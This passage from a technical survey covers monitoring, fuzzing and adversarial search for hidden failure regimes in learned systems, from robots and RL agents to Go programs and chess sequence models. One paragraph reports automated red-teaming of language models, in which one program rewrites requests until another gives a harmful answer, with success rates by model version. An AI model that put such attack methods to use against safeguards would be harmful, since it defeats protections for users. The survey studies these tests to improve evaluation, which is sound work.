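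This share perfectly distinguished familiar runs from replayed recordings from a different dataset. But it predicted failure on the agent's own tasks with an AUC of only about 0.50, partly because the machines accepted at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs, which left hardly any unseen behaviour to predict from. The agents still failed often, nearly always through familiar steps.

Cho and colleagues did much better with features that describe how a run moves through known states, such as how often it visits each one and how many errors occur there. They also included the average unlikeliness of its steps:

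$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 P(a_t \mid q_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ the next action and $T$ the number of steps. Predictions from these features had an AUC of 0.80 for an agent that fixes software and 0.94 for one that handles telephone customers' problems. So some of the behaviour that matters is unusual, but it consists of rare steps and odd combinations of steps that the machine already contains.

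They also turned the machine for the software agent into a monitor that can stop a run early. It flags runs that go round in circles, on average about a third of the way through. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, but 84.3% of all the agent's runs failed. At that rate, 843 of 1,000 runs would fail. The monitor would catch 805 of them but also flag about 132 of the 157 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 84%. Its F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, was 0.904, lower than the 0.914 for a rule that flags every run.

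Unfamiliarity is more predictive for robots. *ReAP* (2026) compared several monitors on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of failures that a monitor flags and the share of successes that it does not flag, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | What it looks for | Cloth | Plates | Cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
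| RND | Data unlike the training data | 0.664 | 0.721 | 0.695 |
| LogpZO | Observations unlikely in successful runs | 0.650 | 0.893 | 0.632 |
| SAFE-MLP | Internal states typical of failed runs | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 |
| *ReAP* | Visible signs of failure and likely results of the next actions | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

RND and LogpZO beat chance on every task, so unfamiliar situations were associated with failure, but the two methods' reliability varied widely. If RND's two error rates were equal on the cloth task, it would miss a third of the failures and raise a false alarm in a third of the successful runs. ReAP, which also takes into account what the robot is about to do, scored best on all three tasks. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) likewise reports that monitors with a learned model of the system's transitions do better than those without one.

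### How far the claim holds

"Concentrates" can mean that a run through an unseen regime is more likely to go wrong, or that most of the runs that go wrong pass through one. CoinRun and the robot tests support the first meaning, at least for some systems. The second also depends on how often unseen regimes occur. Let $u$ be the unseen mass, $a$ the failure rate in runs with unseen behaviour and $b$ the failure rate in all other runs. The share of failures that involve unseen behaviour is

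$$\frac{ua}{ua + (1-u)b}$$

Suppose $u$ is 0.001, half of the runs with unseen behaviour fail, and 1% of the others do. Unseen behaviour is then 50 times as risky, yet it accounts for only about 5% of failures. Even if every run with unseen behaviour failed, the share would be about 9%. Similarly, the software agent and the balancing cart fail so often during familiar behaviour that improving the abstraction's coverage would address few of their failures.

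A distribution shift or a lower failure rate on familiar runs can reverse the result. If a shift raises $u$ to 0.13, the limit calculated for the F-16 in the previous section, and the failure rates stay the same, unseen behaviour accounts for 88% of failures. If only one familiar run in a million fails, unseen behaviour accounts for 99.8% of failures even with $u$ at 0.001. The claim is therefore most plausible for systems that work almost perfectly in the conditions their engineers recorded, which are also the systems operators are most inclined to trust.

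The same formula applies to surprises, with $a$ and $b$ as the rates at which runs surprise the operator. For an operator who relies on the diagram, $a$ is close to 1, because they assume that anything missing from it cannot happen. But $b$ is not zero. Every mode of the autopilot that Rushby modelled was documented, yet the crew did not expect it to climb through 5,000 feet.

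## Sampling guided by coverage

A system that almost never fails in familiar conditions also rarely shows anything new in ordinary recordings. Engineers who don't want to wait for a rare regime can generate inputs themselves and favour those that take the system somewhere it has not been. Coverage-guided sampling does this in a loop:

1. Start with a pool of inputs, the seeds.
2. Pick a seed and change it slightly to get a mutant.
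3. Run the system on the mutant and record the trace.
4. If the system fails, store the mutant as a failure.
5. If it does not fail but reaches something new, add the mutant to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
6. Return to step 2.

The pool lets small changes add up. Suppose the cruise controller enters hold after thirty seconds at a standstill, and a mutation lengthens a stop by five seconds with probability 1/10. An input with no stop needs six such mutations to reach hold, and the chance that six in a row succeed is one in a million. But if the loop keeps each longer stop and mutates that one next, it needs about ten tries per step, or 60 in total. This works only if a ten-second stop counts as new compared with a five-second one.

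Du and colleagues built such a loop for their speech recogniser. Their mutants are audio clips with added noise or a different speed, pitch or volume. A person should still hear the same words, so the loop alters a clip's volume, speed and clarity at most once each. A mutant counts as a failure if the error rate of its transcript exceeds a threshold.

Because the loop steers towards unusual inputs, engineers can use its runs to extend an abstraction but not to bound the unseen mass.

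### Scoring a test set on a grid

To decide what counts as new, Du and colleagues use the grid of boxes they built from the recordings. Let $\hat S_M$ be the boxes that the recordings visited and $\hat S_T$ the boxes that the tests visit, and let $\hat\delta_M$ and $\hat\delta_T$ be the matching sets of arrows. Basic state coverage is the share of recorded boxes that the tests revisit, and basic transition coverage is the share of recorded arrows:

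$$\text{BSCov} = \frac{|\hat S_T \cap \hat S_M|}{|\hat S_M|} \qquad\qquad \text{BTCov} = \frac{|\hat\delta_T \cap \hat\delta_M|}{|\hat\delta_M|}$$

The $k$-step state boundary coverage concerns boxes outside the recorded region. The distance between two boxes is the number of grid steps between them, added up over all axes. Let $B_i$ be the set of unrecorded boxes whose nearest recorded box is $i$ steps away. The score is the share of boxes within $k$ steps that the tests reach:

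$$k\text{-SBCov} = \frac{|\hat S_T \cap (B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_k)|}{|B_1 \cup \dots \cup B_k|}$$

Suppose the cruise controller's grid has nine boxes, and hold has a box of its own that no recording has reached:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | empty | hold (unrecorded) | brake |
| Row 2 | empty | follow | empty |
| Row 1 | cruise | empty | empty |

The recordings contain three boxes and the seven arrows of the original diagram. Four unrecorded boxes, including hold's, lie one step from a recorded one, and two corner boxes lie two steps away. Engineers now add four test drives one at a time, with H for hold:

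| Drive added | Basic state | Basic transition | 1-step boundary | 2-step boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C F F C | 2/3 | 4/7 | 0/4 | 0/6 |
| F B B F | 3/3 | 7/7 | 0/4 | 0/6 |
| F B B H H | 3/3 | 7/7 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| C C B B | 3/3 | 7/7 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

After two drives, basic state and basic transition coverage are both complete. A loop guided by either would discard the drive that enters hold, which raises only boundary coverage. The last drive goes straight from cruise to brake, which the diagram does not allow, yet it raises none of the scores because it visits only recorded boxes and its new arrow is not in $\hat\delta_M$.

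A different weakness of boundary coverage is that its denominator includes boxes whether or not the system can enter them. A score of 1/6 may be the highest possible, because the controller can never enter the five empty boxes, or it may mean that the tests missed five boxes the controller can enter.

Du and colleagues evaluated only basic state coverage. Starting from 100 clips and running for 12 hours, the loop raised it from 26.1% to 43.2% on the coarsest grid and from 5.5% to 28.4% on the finest. The training data had already reached every box counted in this increase, so the increase adds no states to the abstraction. They also found that mutants with more transcription errors tended to share fewer boxes with the original clip, but stronger distortion could cause both the errors and the lower overlap. Du and colleagues did not compare the loop with unguided mutation.

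### How fuzzers measure novelty for trained agents

Agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) need a different kind of test input. The fuzzer chooses a starting situation, such as the ground ahead of a walking robot or the positions of other cars, and the agent acts until it finishes or crashes. Researchers have tried several ways to measure how new the resulting sequence of states is.

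Pang, Yuan and Wang, in *MDPFuzz* (2021), use Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell curves that estimate how densely past states fill each part of the state space. One mixture describes single states and another describes pairs of consecutive states. Together they give the density of a run of $M$ states:

$$d = p(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{M-2} \frac{p(s_t, s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)}$$

The density of a run is the density of its first state multiplied, at each step, by the density of the next state given the present one. If the first state has density 0.5 and the next two steps have densities of 0.4 and 0.01, the run has density 0.002, so one unusual step is enough to make the run look new. The fuzzer keeps a mutant if its density is below a threshold or if the agent earns less reward on it than on the seed. It also chooses a seed more often if a small change to it alters the reward a lot.

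CureFuzz, which He, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, uses two small neural networks. The first, $T$, has random weights that never change. The second, $P$, learns to reproduce the first one's output on every state that the fuzzer encounters. The prediction error

$$\|T(s) - P(s)\|^2$$

is small for familiar kinds of state and large for unfamiliar ones. A run's novelty is the average error over its states, so a short visit to an unseen regime can get lost in a long run. To choose the next seed, CureFuzz combines this novelty $i$ with the agent's total reward $r$ and a measure $r'$ of how far a small change to the start moves the final state:

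$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma r'$$

The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights, and the fuzzer picks seeds in proportion to $E$. A seed can therefore have a high $E$ because it is new or because the agent already does badly on it.

Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of behaviours. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) describes each run by two numbers. For a simulated moon landing, these are the lander's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. The possible values are divided into a 50-by-50 grid. The MAP-Elites algorithm stores the run with the lowest reward in each cell and mutates the stored runs. Novelty Search ignores the reward and favours behaviour far from any already found.

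MAP-Elites filled 14% more cells than random testing in the moon-landing task and 7% more in a taxi game. MDPFuzz did no better than random testing in any of the three tasks. Guidance can therefore uncover more behaviour, but the gain was modest even in the number of cells filled, which MAP-Elites is designed to increase.

### Five fuzzers against random testing

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzers with random testing in three simulated environments. The environments were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and CARLA, a city-driving simulator. The fuzzers were MDPFuzz; CureFuzz; QDFuzz, a quality-diversity fuzzer; G-Model, which generates starting situations with a diffusion model; and SeqDivFuzz, which stops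 a run early if its states resemble those of earlier runs. Each method had five 12-hour trials in each environment.

The main measure was the number of unique crashes. Two crashes count separately if they differ in either the starting situation or the path that follows, so a car that hits the same wall from two slightly different positions produces two unique crashes. To exclude impossible tasks, Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded from the same start. They then grouped similar crash paths into clusters, and the table gives the average number of clusters as "kinds":

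| Method | Walker: tests | Crashes | Kinds | CARLA: tests | Crashes | Kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 1,909 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2,217 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2,380 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2.0 | 2,067 | 77 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 2,175 | 195 | 4.2 |

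On MountainCar, MDPFuzz found 5,861 crashes and random testing 5,731, a difference of about 2%, and every method found two kinds.

Much of the gap on BipedalWalker comes from speed. SeqDivFuzz ran only 7,413 tests, and 1.3% of them crashed, compared with 1.8% for random testing. In CARLA, a random test takes about 18 seconds, so every method ran roughly 2,000 tests and the fuzzer's computing time mattered less. MDPFuzz had the highest average crash count there too, but the standard deviation between repetitions was 55% of the mean.

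CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in every repetition, the same as the number of starting seeds. Both CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds quickly and ran out within eight hours, so their totals partly reflect when they stopped. He and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking on this task, with 658 crashes for CureFuzz and 126 for MDPFuzz.

Methods that find many crashes do not always find many kinds of crash. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but only two kinds, fewer than random testing. Two is probably the lowest possible value, because the score used to choose the number of clusters is undefined for a single cluster. Varied inputs also do not guarantee varied behaviour. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes started from eight clusters of terrain, compared with two for every other method, but its robots fell in only two ways. The number of kinds matters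 more for repairing an abstraction, because a thousand crashes through the same missing transition reveal only one transition to add.

Varied starting situations may still help with retraining. Kang and colleagues retrained the walker on each method's crashes and ran all six methods again. When the walker was retrained on SeqDivFuzz's 85 crashes, every method found between 2% and 80% fewer crashes than before. When it was retrained on QDFuzz's 2,418 crashes, MDPFuzz found 31% more.

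The methods hardly ever found crashes from the same starting situations. Kang and colleagues conclude that the fuzzers explore different regions and recommend combining them. The low overlap is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be right. Mazouni and colleagues describe the walker's terrain as 15 values with four options each, which allows about a billion terrains. If 1.8% of these cause a crash, two independent random tests that each found 8,026 crashes would have about three in common. Kang and colleagues treat the values as continuous, which makes a match even less likely.

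### What the guidance contributed

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, removed MDPFuzz's density estimate to test how much it contributes. Without it, the fuzzer is still more likely to select sensitive seeds, but it keeps a mutant only if the agent earns less reward.

The original work found that density guidance helped find more faults, but Mazouni and Gotlieb discovered serious bugs in its code. In a task where several agents navigate together, the pool stored the end of each run instead of its start, so the mutants began from finished runs. With the bugs fixed, the unguided fuzzer found more faults than the guided one in every original task except CARLA, three of the four.

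They then rewrote both versions from scratch and ran each for 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The unguided version found at least as many faults in all seven, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Since both versions ran the same number of tests, the slow density calculation cannot explain the result. They tried twenty more combinations of settings and found none that would justify the guidance. Both versions still beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so sensitivity and falling rewards appear to account for most of MDPFuzz's success.

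Kang and colleagues cite this replication as their reason for using an updated MDPFuzz, which they describe as lightweight and driven by sensitivity. The 11,945 crashes it found are therefore weak evidence for coverage guidance and better evidence for searching directly for failures.

However, fault counts are not enough to determine whether guidance narrows a coverage gap. Hold is harmless, so a fuzzer that keeps only drives with failures or falling rewards may discard every drive that enters Hold. To find such regimes, a loop needs a rule that rewards novelty for its own sake.

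### The circularity objection

Engineers want the loop to find what the abstraction misses, but they use the abstraction to decide which mutants to keep. The coverage score does not rise when a mutant differs only in ways the abstraction does not distinguish. If hold shares a box with brake, a drive through a traffic jam visits only the brake box, and the loop discards it. The loop also loses the gradual route to hold through longer stops, because a ten-second stop visits the same boxes as a five-second one.

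The choice of abstraction has a large effect on how many faults are found. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of behaviour measurements on BipedalWalker. Compared with random testing, Novelty Search found 90% more faults with one pair and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites, which also uses the reward, varied less and found 11.5% to 30% more faults than random testing across all four pairs.

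The choice of grid resolution can also affect how researchers judge a fuzzer. He et al. count crashes as distinct if they fall into different cells of a grid. For one CARLA agent, CureFuzz found 10 distinct crashes and MDPFuzz found 9 when the grid had five intervals per axis. Counting the same crashes with 100 intervals gave averages of 89.4 and 29.8, so CureFuzz went from slightly ahead to finding about three times as many.

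One response is to use several abstractions at once and keep a mutant if it covers something new in any of them. The speech recogniser's grid uses the three directions in which hidden states vary most. A second grid on the next three directions might separate states that the first one merges, as it could for hold and brake. But every added abstraction makes more mutants count as new. When Du and colleagues slightly distorted clips, more than 85% of the mutants shared with the original at most a tenth of the boxes the two visited between them on the finest grid. If nearly every mutant counts as new, the loop keeps nearly all of them and coverage offers little guidance.

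Measuring novelty on outputs avoids the hidden states. Hold and brake produce different outputs once the traffic moves off, so a long enough test can distinguish them even if the grid does not. Engineers still have to choose which outputs to compare. In the moon-landing task, MAP-Elites found 189% more kinds of faulty touchdown than random testing, but the final states of its failed landings tended to be less varied.

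CureFuzz's prediction error doesn't need boxes either, but it depends on the variables that make up a state. If these are only speeds and distances, a long stop looks no newer than a short one. MDPFuzz's pairs of states have the same limitation. Adding the time since the car last moved would solve the problem, but engineers would add it only if they already suspected that it matters.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

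A longer-running argument concerns coverage of a network's individual units. Neuron coverage, which the testing tool DeepXplore introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the method. It identifies the method's assumption that greater coverage makes errors more likely to appear, and lists the link between coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

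Neuron coverage can reach its maximum almost at once on recurrent networks. In *RNN-Test*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) applied it to a language model with two layers and ten time steps, which gave only 20 "neurons" to cover. Four or fewer inputs brought coverage to 100%, and a search guided by it found no adversarial inputs (those altered slightly to make the model fail). They proposed criteria based on the hidden states instead, which guided the search better on the models they tested.

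In 2023, Yuan and others proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no thresholds and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, for example, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger test set exercises everything the smaller one did.

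Yuan and colleagues suggested updating the NLC score only when it rises, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Processing +10 and −10 before +5 and −5 leaves the score at 100, while the reverse order gives 25 and then 62.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it gives engineers no point at which to stop testing.

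A grid avoids these problems because it has finitely many boxes, and each stays covered once a test has visited it. But the grid again merges everything in the same box. Kim and colleagues think there may be a continuous criterion, perhaps based on volume, that never decreases and does not depend on order, though it could take a lot of computation.

Kim and colleagues also dispute how Yuan and others judged the criterion. Yuan and others assumed that a set of adversarial images should score higher than a set of ordinary test images because it reveals more faults. Kim and colleagues reply that a test set made up only of edge cases can reveal many faults and still have low coverage. An engineer who tested the cruise controller only with sudden cut-ins might record hundreds of crashes and never learn what the car does in a traffic jam.

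## Adversarial search for unseen regimes

Novelty-driven fuzzers keep an input because the system did something new on it, harmful or not. Adversarial search keeps an input because it brings the system closer to a failure, or to a disagreement with a reference such as the rules of a game or a second system. It looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} J(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs the search may use, and $J(x)$ scores how badly the system behaves on $x$ or how far it departs from the reference. $J$ need not depend on an abstraction, so the search can avoid the circularity of coverage scores. Each failure it finds comes with a trace, and if the abstraction rejects that trace, engineers have found a coverage gap.

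### Learning where a system fails

A good system fails so rarely that a search has little to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoids trained to stand without falling. A typical one fell once in 110,000 runs, after about 300,000 training runs. Uesato and colleagues therefore learned from earlier versions of the same agent, which fell much more often:

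1. During training, record each starting pose, the agent's stage of training and whether it fell.
2. Train a second network to predict the probability $f(x)$ of a fall from pose $x$.
3. Draw a batch of poses from the normal starting distribution and compute $f$ for each, which is cheap.
4. Run the final agent from the pose with the highest $f$. If it stays up, return to step 3.

The search works even if the predicted probabilities are far too high, as long as they rank the poses correctly. For example, it works if the final agent is a thousand times safer than an early version but still struggles with the same poses.

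They compared this method with random testing and with replaying the starts that had caused failures in training. The table gives the expected number of runs to the first failure, as a median over five agents:

| Task | Random testing | Replayed failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | No usable failures | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

The search guided by the predictor needed 198 times fewer runs than random testing for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. The reduction in time was smaller, since random testing on the humanoid took 77 hours and the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Replaying past failures is simpler, but one humanoid had learned to handle every start from which it had once fallen and still fell from others.

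The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If the cruise controller learned hold late in training, records from earlier versions would not show it. The search also draws its starting conditions from the usual distribution, so a search over motorway drives would not produce a city traffic jam.

### Starting with the hardest tasks

Engineers without such records can use what they know about the task. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) proposes Prior Random Testing, which combines a guess about which starting states are hardest with an even spread of tests. It places each new test in or near the widest gap between earlier ones and favours the edges of the range. Suppose one variable runs from 0 to 1 and the tests so far are at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test goes near 1, which is 0.3 from the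 nearest earlier test, and the one after that goes near 0.5. With several variables, the method sets them one at a time.

The edges are usually hard, since a cart that starts fast with a tilted pole is difficult to balance. In Mountain Car the hardest start should be at rest in the valley, so Lin and colleagues remapped the range to favour the middle. They tested agents that failed in at most 0.23% of random tests and counted the tests needed to find one failure, averaged over 20 repetitions:

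| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 |

The method needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. On the humanoid, its advantage over CureFuzz was not statistically significant.

In Cart Pole every successful run earns exactly 500, so the reward gives MDPFuzz and CureFuzz no hint of where failure is near. In Mountain Car, low rewards surround the failures and lead MDPFuzz straight to them. The engineers' guess was also slightly wrong there, because the failures lay to one side of the middle. (The fuzzers' counts appear to exclude the 2,000 passing tests that each received as seeds.)

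Searching the situations that seem difficult would not lead anyone to hold, since standing still is one of the easiest things a car can do. Spreading the search evenly might find it, but only if the length of a standstill is one of the variables.

### Training the environment to cause failures

Some failures depend on a sequence of events and not just on the start. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the random events in a simulator at every step, and reinforcement learning teaches it to choose events that make the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied this to a prototype of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search program earned

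$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of event $x_t$ in state $s_t$. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so once the program can cause a failure, it looks for the most likely way to cause one.

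Suppose the car ahead of the cruise controller stays put for another second with probability 0.9. Thirty such seconds have probability 0.04, for which the search program subtracts 3.2 points. It subtracts 6.9 for a single event with probability 0.001, so the traffic jam would score higher if both ended in a failure. Hold is not a failure, but Lee and colleagues let engineers define the target event, which could be "the diagram rejects this run". The difficulty would be defining $d$, the distance to that event. The distance to a near miss between aircraft is obvious, but someone who has never seen hold would not know that a 25-second stop is closer to it than a 5-second one.

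Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters drawn from a model of US air traffic and found near collisions in 18. In one, a pilot was instructed to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot's aircraft was then below the other and climbed towards it. Near collisions may also have been possible in the other 82 encounters, but missed by the search.

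Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that the most likely failure gives a bound, because no other failure is more likely. This bounds the probability of each individual failure, but not their total probability. A million different failures, each with a probability of one in a billion, have a total probability of one in a thousand. Koren and colleagues also warn that the search can settle on a local optimum, in which case a more likely failure may exist.

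### The Go program that lost to a weak player

The search program can also be an opponent, such as an adversarial policy, which is a player trained only to beat one particular system. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained one against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, a method called self-play.

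The adversary instead played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, but it could not read the network's weights. Wang and colleagues trained it first against weak early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The adversary won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the search.

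The second adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary's win rate depended on how many positions KataGo examined before each move, which Go programmers call visits:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
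|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it steers the game into positions KataGo misjudges.

Players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited this weakness earlier. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that a copy of the program would exploit, but the copy misjudges the rings too. Strong human players had little reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs.

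An abstraction built from self-play games would therefore probably lack this regime. An estimate of unseen mass from those games could be tiny and still be correct for self-play. Against the adversary, almost every game ends in the missing regime, so the total variation distance between self-play games and games against the adversary is close to 1.

The regime also occurs in other superhuman programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

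However, finding the ring strategy took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, compared with 0.13% for the passing trick.

### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games. A later version, using just 32 visits, won all 50 test games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

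Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against a newly trained attacker. The defended programs all used 65,536 visits:

| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Longer training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

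The program from the nine rounds beat all the earlier attackers but lost to the last one, which was trained with about a quarter as much compute as the program itself. The transformer result suggests that the usual network design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents of its own strength may never explore such positions.

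The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), an attacker that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on that version that doesn't use rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against deeper search.

Defending against a known attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, but nobody had done this by 2024.

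*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result outside games, for a network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Retraining cut one attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker found a different weakness.

### Searching sequence models

In chess, the rules determine exactly which moves are errors. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained sequence models on records of games. The models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on test games. An adversary then played white, always legally, and tried to make the model reply with an illegal move. The table gives the share of games in which it succeeded against a model trained on 16 million human games:

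| How the adversary chose its moves | After 10 moves from a real game | After 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of an illegal reply | 39% | 86% |
| At random | 11% | 50% |
| Least likely move according to the model | 7% | 37% |
| Largest error in the decoded board | 6% | 25% |

Choosing the least likely move, which is a way to search for unfamiliar positions, did worse than random play here. Searching directly for errors did far better and gained most from unfamiliar openings, so looking for unfamiliar positions and looking for errors can work together.

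In the last row, the search objective was a poor stand-in for failure. Balogh and Jelasity trained a decoder to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal state, and the adversary tried to make the decoder's output wrong. But in most cases the decoded board had little influence on the model's moves. A search guided by an abstraction of hidden states could fail for the same reason.

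Many models also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. Tests on shorter games would have missed this.

Automated probing of language models works similarly, with one program rewriting requests until another gives a harmful answer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. The success rate of attacks that made a single attempt at persuasion rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1, while child safety results improved under a different attack. A result for one version or type of harm is therefore weak evidence about the next. These probes find ways to obtain harms that someone has already listed, so they can miss behaviour that nobody thought to score and conversations unlike those the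 attacking program generates.

### Recovering a probability

A search that finds nothing does not limit the probability of failure, because the search may have looked in the wrong places. But if engineers know how likely the search was to choose each input, they can reweight its runs, as they can reweight recordings after a distribution shift. This is importance sampling. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in normal operation and $Q(x)$ its probability in the search. With $c_t = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ runs is

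$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

Suppose one drive in 1,000 normally includes a long traffic jam, but the engineers put a jam in half of their 1,000 test drives. Each jam drive then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each other drive has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. If 400 of the jam drives trigger hold and no other drive does, the estimated probability of hold is

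$$\hat p = \frac{400 \times 0.002}{1000} = 0.0008$$

A thousand ordinary drives would have a 45% chance of missing hold, and estimating its probability as precisely would take about 830,000 drives.

If one drive without a jam also triggers hold, its weight of 2 raises the estimate from 0.0008 to 0.0028. Failures in conditions that the search rarely samples can therefore change the estimate a great deal, and the estimate omits failures in conditions that the search never samples.

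A search that finds nothing can also give a bound. If none of the 1,000 drives had triggered hold, the rule of three would limit its probability under the search distribution to 0.003. Multiplying by the weights would then limit the probability that a normal drive has a jam and triggers hold to 0.000006. For drives without a jam, the limit would be 0.006, twice as high as 1,000 normal drives would give.

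Uesato and colleagues applied this to their failure predictor $f$. They drew starts from the normal distribution, kept each with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and weighted failures by $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$, with a constant to correct for the discarded starts. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 humanoid runs instead of 510,000, and 750 driving runs instead of 11,000. They acknowledge that a limited sample will often underestimate the risk if the predictions are too low for some starts.

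Most other searches in this section do not come with such probabilities. The Go adversary's 97.3% win rate, for example, does not estimate how often KataGo loses in ordinary play.

### Failures that operation may never reach

An unrestricted search can produce failures that no engineer could prevent, such as an oncoming car that swerves at the last moment. It may also keep finding the same failure. Once adaptive stress testing has caused one, it only tries to make that failure more likely and doesn't look for others. MADRID, described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), addresses this by using quality-diversity search to look for adversarial game situations, without training an opponent.

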